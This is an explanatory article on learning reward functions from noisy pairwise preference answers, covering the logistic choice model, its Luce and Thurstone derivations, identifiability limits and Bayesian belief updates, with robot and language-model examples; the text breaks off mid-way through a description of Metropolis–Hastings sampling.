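# Noisy answers to preference queries: the logistic likelihood and what a query can teach

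## Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person values from their choices. In a *preference query*, a system shows the person two options, such as two routes a robot could take across a room or two replies a chatbot could give, and asks which is better. The system uses the answers to estimate a *reward function*, which gives every option a number, higher for options the person likes more. It can then look for behaviour that earns a high reward. Roboticists use the method to fit machines to their users, and AI developers use it to train language models.

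People sometimes answer against their own preferences because they misread a clip, get tired, or face two options so alike that their choice is nearly random. Most researchers therefore treat an answer as evidence about the person's values. The usual model makes the probability of each answer a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in reward between the options.

### Why ask for comparisons

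Scores can show how much better one route is than another, as when someone rates one 4 out of 5 and the other 2, but people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judging aesthetic quality gave average scores ranging from 2.30 for the strictest to 3.65 for the most lenient, and the share of scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. When the annotators compared pairs instead, each person's ranking correlated modestly better with the group's consensus, at between 0.777 and 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for scores. Annotators still differed in how they used ties, with some never declaring one and another declaring one on about a quarter of the pairs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that comparisons were faster and more consistent than ratings, but with only eight participants.

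In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They found that comparisons were less noisy than scores and usually quicker to collect, but typically provided less information. The better choice therefore depends on how much noisier the scores are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that when many questions are asked and spread evenly, comparisons give the lower worst-case error once the noise in scores exceeds the noise in comparisons by a large enough factor, and that factor does not depend on the number of answers or items.

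Scores can also be harder to learn from than comparisons, even when nobody misuses the scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. In one test, they replaced the comparisons with each clip's true total reward, supplied by a program. On the robot tasks, learning to predict comparisons worked much better than learning to predict totals, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, where they had clipped the rewards, neither method did consistently better.

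The other alternative is a demonstration: the person performs the task, and the system infers the reward from the performance. Many tasks rule this out. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the examples of moving a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. People can often recognise behaviour they could never produce. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. Similarly, annotators are often better at choosing between two text responses than at writing one, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

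Demonstrations can mislead even where people can give them. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, so a car that copied its owner would drive less cautiously than the owner wants.

Still, a demonstration records an action at every moment of the task, whereas a choice between two options yields at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no. Where demonstrations exist, Bıyık uses them to form a rough first estimate of the reward, then refines it with comparisons. Because each comparison yields so little information, a system that asks poorly chosen questions can exhaust a person's patience and learn almost nothing, so much of the theory is about choosing questions well.

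### Features, rewards and margins

To learn from a choice, a system needs a description of each option. This description is a list of numbers called the *feature vector*, φ. In robotics the option is usually a trajectory, the whole course of a movement. For a driving trajectory, Bıyık suggests average speed and the smallest distance to another car as features. For a robot crossing a room, the features might be its speed and its clearance from obstacles, each in some fixed unit. A fast trajectory that passes close to the furniture could have φ = (4, 1), and a slow one that stays well away could have φ = (1, 4).

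The *reward weights*, w, say how much the person values each feature. Under a *linear reward*, an option's reward is the weighted sum of its features:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂.

If w = (2, 1), the quick trajectory earns 2×4 + 1×1 = 9 and the slow one earns 2×1 + 1×4 = 6. The system can measure φ for any trajectory, but it has to learn w.

Two more quantities describe the query itself. The *feature difference*, ψ, is the first option's feature vector minus the second's, here (4, 1) − (1, 4) = (3, −3): the first trajectory is three units faster and has three units less clearance. The *margin*, m, is the difference in reward,

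m = w·ψ,

which comes to 2×3 + 1×(−3) = 3, the same as 9 − 6. A positive margin means that the person prefers the first option, a negative margin means that the person prefers the second, and the size of the margin says by how much.

The margin depends on the options only through ψ, so two pairs of trajectories with the same ψ are the same query under this model. A pair with features (5, 2) and (2, 5), for example, is equivalent to the pair above. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, therefore write a query as ψ. Whatever the options have in common cancels. If both trajectories have the same speed, the first entry of ψ is zero, and the margin does not depend on how much the person values speed. Adding ten to the reward of every trajectory would also cancel, leaving every margin unchanged, so we cannot learn from a comparison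 how good an option is in absolute terms.

The linear form is restrictive because more of a feature with a positive weight is always better, so the best option tends to lie at an extreme. Bıyık encountered this problem with a robot that played a variant of mini-golf, in which users valued eight targets differently. The options that maximised a linear reward always lay near the corners of the region the robot could reach, and the linear learner kept proposing shots at the boundary. A more flexible reward model, trained on the same number of queries (15), predicted users' choices significantly better. A designer can sometimes keep the linear form by choosing better features, such as distance from a preferred speed instead of speed itself.

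### Belief and the query loop

A few answers rarely fix w, so the system keeps a *belief*: a probability distribution over the possible weights. The belief before an answer is the *prior*, and the belief after it is the *posterior*. Suppose a system considers only two possibilities, that the person mainly values speed or mainly values clearance, and starts with even odds. The person picks the faster of two trajectories. The system might then put 80% on speed and 20% on clearance, which is its posterior, and also its prior for the next question. The rule behind the change is Bayes' rule,

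p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w),

which multiplies the prior probability of each w by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty remains in a belief. For a list of possible weights it is

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

and the logarithm to base 2 makes the unit the bit. Even odds between two possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely possibilities have 2 bits. At 80 to 20 the entropy is about 0.72 bits, at 90 to 10 it is about 0.47, and certainty has none.

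The system starts from a prior over w. It picks the available query with the largest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer should lower the entropy. After the person answers, the system applies Bayes' rule, and the posterior becomes the prior for the next round. This is called *active* learning because the system chooses its own queries. Sadigh and colleagues used an older selection rule and found that, in simulated driving, their active method approached the right reward faster than non-active methods.

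Real systems have to approximate most of this. The weights can take any value, so Biyik and colleagues represent the belief by a set of sampled weight vectors. They keep the length of w at or below 1, because doubling every weight leaves the person's true ranking of the options unchanged. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable, so the system optimizes only the next query. The person still has to wait while the computer searches for it, so the same researchers developed ways to choose a batch of queries at once.

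The loop also relies on two assumptions about the person: their weights stay the same from one question to the next, and each answer depends only on those weights and the current query, not on earlier answers. A person who changes their mind partway through violates the first assumption, and one who answers to seem consistent violates the second.

### The same algebra in language models

In a language-model reward model, the options are two responses to the same prompt, and the network computes the features, so nobody has to specify ones such as speed. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the usual design. A pretrained language model processes the prompt and response, and the top layer's output at the final token, a long list of numbers, serves as the feature vector. A linear layer then computes the reward, a single number, from this vector. This is again w·φ, but φ has far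 more entries, and most have no plain meaning.

Sun and van der Schaar write the reward in this form and make the chance of each answer depend on w·ψ, the weights times the difference between the two responses' features. Recent work on choosing queries for language models uses the same set-up. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains a linear reward on the outputs of a frozen Gemma 2 model, and *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) also assumes a reward linear in the features.

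The match is not perfect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) puts small non-linear networks on top of the frozen features, so ψ alone no longer determines the margin. The same difference can produce a larger margin in one region of feature space than in another. The match is also imperfect when training adjusts the language model as well as the final layer, because φ then changes while the system is learning w. In both cases, the likelihood still depends on the reward difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences.

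### A robot and two hypotheses

A small example shows how errors affect the value of a question. A robot's trajectories have two features, speed and clearance, and there are two hypotheses about the user's weights on them, w. Under F (for fast), w = (2, 1), so a unit of speed is worth twice as much as a unit of clearance. Under C (for clearance), w = (1, 2), and the reverse is true. The two vectors have the same length, so the hypotheses differ only in the balance between the features. The system begins with a probability of one half on each hypothesis, which is 1 bit of entropy.

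It can ask one of four queries. For ψ = (0.1, −0.1), the margin under F is 2×0.1 + 1×(−0.1) = 0.1, and under C it is 1×0.1 + 2×(−0.1) = −0.1. The same sum gives the rest:

| Feature difference ψ | First option compared with the second | Margin under F | Margin under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | barely faster, barely less clearance | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| (1, −1) | faster, less clearance | 1 | −1 |
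| (3, −3) | much faster, much less clearance | 3 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | faster and more clearance | 3 | 3 |

If the user never made a mistake, only the signs in the last two columns would matter. One answer to any query with opposite signs under F and C would settle the question, so the small differences (0.1, −0.1) would work as well as the large ones (3, −3). For (1, 1), the user would pick the first option under either hypothesis. But a real user may well make mistakes, particularly when two trajectories are almost identical, so choosing among the four queries also requires considering how likely the user is to err on each.

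## The logistic model of a human answer

The *logistic answer model* gives the robot the chance that its user will err on each of those four queries. For a person with reward weights w, it sets

P(first option chosen | w) = σ(βm) = σ(βw·ψ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the *logistic* or *sigmoid function*. This S-shaped curve turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is one half, large positive numbers give values near 1, and large negative numbers give values near 0. The *rationality coefficient*, β, says how reliably answers follow the margin m. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the curve steepens until the person never errs. The second option has the remaining probability, 1 − σ(βm), which equals σ(−βm), so it makes no difference which option comes first. With β = 1 the model gives:

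| Size of the margin | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Error rate | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | no preferred option | even |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 20 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 403 to 1 |

People pick the option they like less 47.5% of the time at a margin of 0.1, about 4.7% of the time at a margin of 3, and about 0.25% of the time at a margin of 6. A user who mainly values speed would therefore choose the slower of the two nearly identical trajectories, ψ = (0.1, −0.1), almost half the time, but the slower of the two very different ones, ψ = (3, −3), less than 5% of the time.

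In the last column, the odds of choosing the first option are e^(βm), so each extra unit of βm multiplies them by e, about 2.72.

The formula has several origins. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things with no physical unit, such as handwriting quality, from the judgments of observers who do not always answer the same way twice. He assumed Gaussian noise, which gives a slightly different curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied the logistic version in the 1920s to rate players from tournament results, and chess federations still use a form of it in Elo ratings. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it to statisticians in 1952, which is why machine-learning papers call it the Bradley–Terry model. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that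 every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes Luce's rule.

### Luce's derivation: constant odds

Luce's axiom is a condition on choices alone, with no mention of rewards or noise. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone with only tea and coffee to choose from takes tea twice as often as coffee, they must still take tea twice as often as coffee after milk joins the menu. Luce proved that, as long as no choice is ever certain, the axiom holds exactly when each option i has a positive number vᵢ such that

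P(i chosen from a set S) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ, with the sum running over every option j in S.

For two options the odds are v₁/v₂. Because every vᵢ is positive, we can write it as e^(βRᵢ) for some number Rᵢ. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by e^(βR₁) gives

P(first) = e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂))) = σ(βm).

Writing vᵢ as an exponential does not restrict the choices further, since any positive number is the exponential of some number. The substantive assumption comes when a system takes Rᵢ to be the reward w·φ, a weighted sum of features that a designer chose or a network learned.

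The axiom implies that odds multiply along a chain, which a researcher can check without knowing any rewards. Suppose a person picks A over B 73.1% of the time, which is odds of 2.72, and picks B over C equally often. The odds of A over C must then be 2.72 × 2.72, or about 7.4, which is a probability of 88.1%. If the person instead picked A over C 75% or 99% of the time over repeated choices, no rewards for A, B and C could make the logistic model fit.

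### Thurstone's derivation: noisy impressions

The other derivation starts from a process inside the person. In Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, an observer's impression of a specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the observer chooses whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. Economists call models of this kind *random utility* models. Write the impression of each option as its true reward plus an error, ε. The person chooses the first option when

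R₁ + ε₁ > R₂ + ε₂, which is the same as ε₂ − ε₁ < m.

The chance of each answer therefore depends on the margin and on the distribution of the difference between the two errors. To get the logistic curve, we assume the errors are independent draws from a *Gumbel distribution*, for which P(ε < x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Its density looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The Gumbel distribution is best known as a limiting distribution for the largest of many independent draws.

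The proof that Yellott (1977) gives in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* turns the choice into a race. Take β = 1 and define Y = e^(−ε) for each option. If ε has a Gumbel distribution, then P(Y > y) = e^(−y), so Y behaves like the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays. Exponentiating both sides of the condition R₁ + ε₁ > R₂ + ε₂ and rearranging gives

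Y₁/v₁ < Y₂/v₂, where v₁ = e^(R₁) and v₂ = e^(R₂).

Each side is again a random waiting time, and a higher reward makes the wait shorter on average. The person picks the option whose clock rings first. The chance that this is the first option is

∫₀^∞ v₁e^(−v₁t) × e^(−v₂t) dt = v₁/(v₁ + v₂).

The first factor is the probability density of the first clock ringing at time t, and the second is the chance that the other clock has not yet rung. The result is Luce's rule, so P(first) = σ(m).

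For any other positive β, the errors scale by 1/β, so each has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. Doubling the rationality coefficient β therefore halves the typical error in a person's impression of an option.

This derivation does not show that human errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Yellott proves that other, less natural distributions of the individual errors also produce a logistic difference, so we cannot infer the Gumbel from pairwise choices alone. But if choices among three options also obey Luce's axiom, and the errors are independent and identically distributed, the Gumbel is the only possibility.

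An error that shifts the perceived merit of both options equally does not make answers noisier, because it appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. Thurstone gives the example of an observer in a generous mood who sees more merit than usual in both handwriting specimens.

### Gaussian noise and the probit curve

Thurstone's own choice was the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. If each error is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, the difference between two errors has standard deviation √2·s, and

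P(first) = Φ(m/(√2·s)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the *probit* model. To compare its shape with the logistic curve, we have to put the two on the same scale. Setting √2·s to about 1.70 brings them as close together as possible, and gives these error rates:

| Size of the margin | Logistic error rate (β = 1) | Probit error rate |
|---|---|---|
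| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.477 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

The two probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point. At a margin of 1, an experimenter would need nearly 9,000 answers to separate 0.269 from 0.278 by two standard errors. Unsurprisingly, experiments have provided little evidence about which curve is right. Yellott reports that a table in Luce's 1959 book already showed almost identical predictions for pairs, and that both models fitted a large set of pairwise choices published by Richard Dawkins in 1969 very well. Dawkins's own threshold model fitted them very well too. Thurstone was not firmly committed to his Gaussian assumption and suggested that others try triangular distributions.

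The logistic is more convenient than the normal distribution. *Logit Model*, lecture slides for an advanced econometrics course, justifies the Gumbel assumption on the grounds that it gives simple closed-form probabilities, whereas the normal distribution function Φ has no closed form.

The difference matters for surprising answers, because the probit curve has thinner tails. Suppose some w implies a margin of 10 in favour of one trajectory, and the person picks the other. The logistic model gives that answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and the probit model about 1 in 470 million. Statisticians usually measure the penalty for a bad prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is about 10 under the logistic model and 20 under the probit. For large margins, the logistic penalty grows in proportion to the margin, and the probit penalty in proportion to its square. A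 single mistaken tap on an easy question can therefore count much more heavily against the correct w under the probit model.

### What answers can and cannot identify

A constant added to every reward cancels out of the margin, so no number of answers can reveal it. For language models, the constant can even differ between prompts, because annotators compare replies to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is, and the annotator prefers a reply naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. Adding 100 to the reward of every reply to this question and subtracting 50 from the reward of every reply to another question would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. So if a reward model gives 5 to a reply about South Africa and 3 to a reply about cooking, the comparisons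 alone give no reason to think the first reply is better.

The scale of the reward raises a different problem. The quantity inside the sigmoid is

βw·ψ = β × (length of w) × (length of ψ) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and ψ. The system knows ψ, but β and the length of w appear only as a product. Take the robot's user with w = (2, 1) and β = 1, and the query ψ = (1, −1). The margin is 1 and the user picks the faster trajectory 73.1% of the time. A user with w = (4, 2) and β = 0.5 has a margin of 2, half the reliability, and exactly the same 73.1%. The two would agree in the same way on every other query.

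One of these users might care a great deal about speed but answer carelessly, while the other cares less but answers attentively. Both give each answer with the same probability, so no amount of data from these queries could distinguish them. This does not affect predictions of the next answer, but it matters when weighing one person's rewards against another's, because their answers do not show who has more at stake.

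Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Thurstone took one specimen as the zero of his scale and the spread of its impressions as the unit. Bierlaire's *Logit with multiple alternatives* sets the noise scale to 1, as economists usually do, and the weights can then have any length. Researchers can instead fix the length of w at 1 and let β describe the noise. This changes w = (2, 1) and β = 1 to w = (0.894, 0.447) and β = 2.236, with the same probabilities. A system can also set β to 1 and allow any w up to some maximum length, but then a short w represents a noisier person as well as weaker preferences.

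Even with w normalised, β depends on the units of the features. If a designer records both speed and clearance in units ten times smaller, every ψ becomes ten times longer, and β must fall to a tenth to describe the same person. Changing the units of only one feature also changes the direction of w. In the simulations in *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) fix the scale by giving w a length of 1 and scaling each feature to have a variance of 1 across random behaviour. They write the model without β, which is equivalent to β = 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the margin between two random trajectories then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and at a margin of 1.4 the simulated user errs about one time in five. If the features were a tenth as large and β were still 1, that margin would shrink to 0.14 and the error rate would rise to about 46%, which is close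 to guessing.

A value of β from one study therefore means little in another unless both normalise w and scale the features in the same way. Answers do carry information about the product of β and the length of w, since this product must be small for someone who often contradicts their own earlier choices. Once a system has fixed these conventions, it can estimate β from the answers.

### More than two options

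Luce's rule already covers longer menus. With K options, the chance of choosing option i is

P(i) = e^(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βRⱼ), with the sum running over all K options.

Machine-learning researchers call this the *softmax* function, and for K = 2 it reduces to σ(βm). Bıyık and colleagues use it for a robot that shows a person several trajectories and asks which is best. With β = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the best option 66.5% of the time, the middle one 24.5% and the worst 9.0%. The odds of picking the best option over the middle one are 2.72 to 1, the same as they would be without the worst option.

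This constancy becomes implausible when some options are near-copies of each other. Suppose a person likes two routes equally and picks each half of the time, and the robot then adds a third route that differs from the first by a few millimetres. Softmax assigns each route a probability of one third, so the first route and its copy together receive two thirds of the choices, though the person has no new reason to favour that way of crossing the room. This happens because the model draws an independent error for the copy, which gives that way of crossing a second chance to look best. A real person's impressions of the first route and its copy would rise and fall together. *Logit Model* lists such unrealistic substitution patterns as the drawback of the Gumbel assumption.

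Yellott considers a version of this case that the model handles well. A person chooses one drink from a table with a coffee, a tea and a milk, and then from a table with k identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same at both tables, and under softmax it is, because each drink gains the same number of copies. Yellott proves that among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the one with Gumbel errors has this property for every k. This is a better reason to use the Gumbel than mathematical convenience, but it doesn't cover the case where the robot duplicates only one route.

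### Assumptions about the person

To learn from a series of answers, a system multiplies their probabilities. If aᵢ is +1 when the person chose the first option in query i and −1 when they chose the second, then

P(all answers | w) = σ(βa₁w·ψ₁) × σ(βa₂w·ψ₂) × … × σ(βaₙw·ψₙ).

Liu and colleagues estimate the weights by finding the w that makes this product largest. The multiplication relies on the query loop's assumption that earlier answers do not influence later ones. Someone who sees the same pair ten times and remembers their first answer may repeat it. The model would then count the ten answers as separate pieces of evidence, even though the person made only one judgment.

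The loop also assumes a fixed w, which may be nearly true for one person in one sitting, but developers of language models commonly pool answers from many annotators. Thurstone treated moving from one observer to a group as an additional assumption, and thought it safe if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen. If half of the annotators strongly prefer a joking reply and the other half strongly prefer a serious one, the pooled answers divide evenly. The fitted logistic model then has a margin of zero, as if every annotator were indifferent.

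The standard logistic model makes the error rate depend only on the margin. Thurstone's general law let each specimen have its own amount of noise, with more for ambiguous specimens. The logistic model follows his simplest special case, which gives every specimen the same amount. Thurstone recommended that case only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal noise to be more useful.

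The logistic model predicts the same error rate for any two queries with the same margin, even if one is easier to answer. For the robot's user, with w = (2, 1), the queries ψ = (1, −1) and ψ = (0.5, 0) both have a margin of 1, so the model predicts a 27% error rate for each. In the first query, the user has to weigh speed against clearance. In the second, the trajectories have equal clearance and one is faster, so a user who can see the difference in speed faces no trade-off and should make far fewer mistakes.

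## How one noisy answer changes the belief

If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every weight vector that disagrees with it. A user who picked the first option would have a positive margin, w·ψ > 0, so the system could discard every weight vector with a negative margin. The boundary between the weights it keeps and those it discards is the set where w·ψ = 0, which passes through the origin at right angles to ψ. This boundary is a line with two features and a plane with three. For the query ψ = (1, −1), it is the line w₁ = w₂, and a user who picked the faster trajectory would have to value a unit of speed more than a unit of clearance.

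Cuts like this narrow the belief quickly. Error-free answers depend only on the direction of w, and with two features the possible directions form a circle. A well-chosen query halves the remaining range, so ten answers would reduce it from 360 degrees to about a third of a degree.

But a single slip permanently rules out the true weights. Suppose the user's weights are (2, 1) and they tap the slower trajectory by accident. The system then gives a probability of zero to every w with w₁ > w₂, including the true one. Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales, so no later answer can make those probabilities positive again. If the user then answers the same query correctly, the weights on the other side of the line also get a probability of zero, and none are left. With an error rate of 4.7%, which the logistic model gives at a margin of 3, the chance of at least one slip in 20 answers is 62%.

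### From a cut to a reweighting

The answer y is +1 if the person picks the first option and −1 if they pick the second. Under the logistic model with β = 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief at each w by σ(yw·ψ) and then rescales. The multiplier is small for weights that strongly favour the option the person didn't pick, but it never reaches 0, so later answers can raise the belief at any w again. The boundary is where it was before, but the belief now falls off gradually across it.

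Take the robot's two hypotheses, F with w = (2, 1) and C with w = (1, 2), and the query ψ = (1, −1). The margin is 1 under F and −1 under C. If the user picks the faster trajectory, then

new odds of F to C = old odds × σ(1)/σ(−1) = old odds × e,

because σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ for any x. Starting from even odds, a few answers to this query have the following effect:

| Answers so far | Odds of F to C | Probability of F |
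|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.50 |
| faster | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| faster, faster | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| faster, faster, slower | 2.72 | 0.73 |

The opposite answer divides the odds by e and so undoes one step. The order of the answers doesn't matter, because their likelihoods multiply. The *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, are often easier to work with because each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount. That amount is 1 for this query, 0.1 for the nearly identical trajectories and 3 for the very different ones.

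For ψ = (1, 1), where the margin is the same under both hypotheses, the odds stay where they were.

Noise can also make a query informative when error-free answers to it would be useless. Suppose two trajectories have equal clearance and the first is faster by one unit, so that ψ = (1, 0). Users of both kinds prefer the first, but the margin is 2 under F and only 1 under C, so a C user, who cares less about speed, picks the slower one by mistake more often. If the user picks the faster trajectory, the odds of F rise by a factor of σ(2)/σ(1) = 1.20. If they pick the slower one, the odds fall to 0.44 of what they were.

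### How many answers it takes

To be 95% confident in F, the system needs odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of ln 19 ≈ 2.94. If F is true and the query has margins of m and −m, the user adds m to the log-odds with probability σ(m) and subtracts m otherwise. The average gain per answer is therefore

mσ(m) − mσ(−m) = m(2σ(m) − 1).

Dividing 2.94 by this gain gives a rough estimate of the number of answers needed:

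| Margin | Average gain in log-odds | Answers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | about 590 |
| 1 | 0.46 | about 6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | about 1 |

The range is so wide because the margin has two effects. When it is small, the user is barely more likely to be right than wrong, and each answer moves the log-odds only slightly.

The number of answers needed varies around these averages. At a margin of 1, the probability of F first passes 95% when the answers for F outnumber the answers for C by three. This takes only three answers 39% of the time, but it can take a dozen or more. At a margin of 0.1, the lead must reach 30, typically with about 310 answers for F and 280 for C. The estimates also assume that the system has the right β and that repetition averages out the user's errors, neither of which is guaranteed.

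### Contradictory answers

Two contradictory answers leave the odds between F and C unchanged only because the margins under F and C are equal and opposite. Under a third hypothesis, E, the user values speed and clearance equally, with w = (1.5, 1.5). The margin for ψ = (1, −1) is zero under E, so each answer has a probability of one half. One answer each way has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under E and 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 under F or C, so the pair raises the odds of E against either one by a factor of 1.27. At ψ = (3, −3) the factor is 5.5, because a user with a strong preference would rarely contradict themselves there. Contradictory answers are therefore evidence that the user is close to indifferent.

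Bıyık saw something similar with real users of a robot that tossed a ball towards two baskets. Some users were unsure how to compare throws that dropped the ball between the baskets, and the system's estimates of their weights were much less certain.

Suppose a person answers the same query n times and picks the first option k times. The likelihood is highest where the model's probability matches the observed share, σ(m) = k/n, which gives m = ln(k/(n − k)). If the person picks the first option three times out of four, the likelihood peaks at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1. If all four answers agree, no finite margin maximizes the likelihood, because a larger margin in favor of the chosen option always makes those answers more probable. The prior then has to stop the weights from growing without limit, for example by capping the length of w.

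### The slope and curvature of the log-likelihood

With many possible weights, it helps to know which way an answer pushes the belief from any given w, and how hard. The logarithm of the likelihood of one answer is

log σ(ym) = −log(1 + e^(−ym)), where m = w·ψ.

Its derivative with respect to m is yσ(−ym). Changing w changes m at the rate ψ, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to w is

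yσ(−ym)ψ.

The gradient always points along ψ or directly against it. Its size depends on σ(−ym), the probability that someone with weights w would have given the other answer, so surprising answers have more influence. At w = (2, 1) and ψ = (3, −3), this factor is 0.047 for the expected answer and 0.953 for the unexpected one, about 20 times as large. The factor can't exceed 1, which limits the influence of any one mistaken answer.

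This is consistent with the first example, where both answers to ψ = (1, −1) moved the log-odds of F and C by exactly 1. An answer moves the log-odds by the total change in its log-likelihood between C and F. In that example, the path between them runs equally far on both sides of the boundary, so each answer is surprising on half of it. For ψ = (1, 0), both hypotheses lie on the same side, and the expected answer moves the log-odds by 0.19 while the surprising one moves them by 0.81.

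Differentiating again gives the curvature. The derivative of yσ(−ym) with respect to m is −y²σ(ym)σ(−ym). Since y² = 1, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to w is

−p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, where p = σ(m).

Here ψψᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ψᵢψⱼ. At a given w, the curvature of the log-likelihood does not depend on the answer y, so a system can calculate it before asking. The curvature is greatest where the person is indifferent, since p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. The matrix of second derivatives, with its sign reversed, is the query's *Fisher information*.

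The log-likelihood's curvature is never positive in any direction, so the likelihood is *log-concave* and its logarithm has no separate peaks or valleys. Adding the log-likelihoods of many answers preserves this property, even if the answers contradict one another. Multiplying the likelihood by a Gaussian prior, or by a uniform prior over weights of length at most 1, also preserves it. For a linear reward, the posterior therefore has no false peak where a program that repeatedly moves uphill could get stuck. This is not guaranteed for a neural network whose parameters enter the reward non-linearly.

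The likelihood also contains no information about directions at right angles to ψ. For ψ = (1, −1), adding the same number to both weights leaves the margin unchanged. The user's answers to this query can show whether speed matters more than clearance, but not how much the two matter in total. To learn that, the system has to ask a query whose ψ points in another direction.

### A Gaussian update

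Slope and curvature are all a system needs for a simple approximate update. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each weight and the covariances between them. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of w. If we replace the log-likelihood with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at μ, the sum of the two is again quadratic, so the approximate posterior is again Gaussian:

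S_new⁻¹ = S⁻¹ + p(1 − p)ψψᵀ

μ_new = μ + yσ(−yμ·ψ) S_new ψ

with p = σ(μ·ψ). The inverse of a covariance matrix measures precision, so the first line adds the query's curvature to the precision the system already had. The second line moves the mean in proportion to how surprising the answer was.

Suppose the prior is N(0, I), so each of the two weights has mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. The system asks ψ = (2, 0), and the person picks the first option. At the prior mean, the margin is 0, so p = 0.5 and p(1 − p) = 0.25. The first entry of ψψᵀ is 4 and the rest are zero, so the precision of the first weight rises from 1 to 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.5. Its mean rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The new mean is (0.5, 0), and the variance of the second weight is still 1.

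The answer leaves the belief about the second weight unchanged only because the two weights are uncorrelated in the prior. Suppose that among earlier users, those who cared more about the first feature also tended to care more about the second, so the designer gives the prior a correlation of 0.5. The same answer then moves the mean to (0.5, 0.25) and lowers the second weight's variance to 0.875, even though the likelihood still doesn't depend on the second weight.

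*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) derives this update in full for a different problem, estimating a language model's score on a benchmark from a fraction of the questions. In that problem, ψ describes a question, w describes the model, and the answer is right or wrong. *Careful Judge* (2026) gives the update for a single unknown number. If the margin has mean b and variance v, its new mean is b + v(z − p)/(1 + vp(1 − p)) and its new variance is v/(1 + vp(1 − p)), where z is 1 if the answer is the first option and 0 if it is the second. In the example, the margin is twice the first weight, so v = 4. The new mean is then 1 and the new variance is 2, which matches the calculation above.

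The update is approximate. If the same person now picks the second option for ψ = (2, 0), the two answers together should return the mean to 0. The approximation gives about −0.02 instead, because the system evaluates the second answer's slope and curvature at a different point from the first's.

### Computing the belief in practice

Robotics researchers have mostly avoided assuming a shape for the posterior and represented it with samples instead. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for preference-based learning, supply a sampled belief as the standard option. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, drew 1,000 weight vectors with an adaptive form of the *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm, which works as follows:

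1. Start at some w and calculate the prior times the likelihood of all the answers so far.
2. Propose a random nearby w′ and do the same calculation there.
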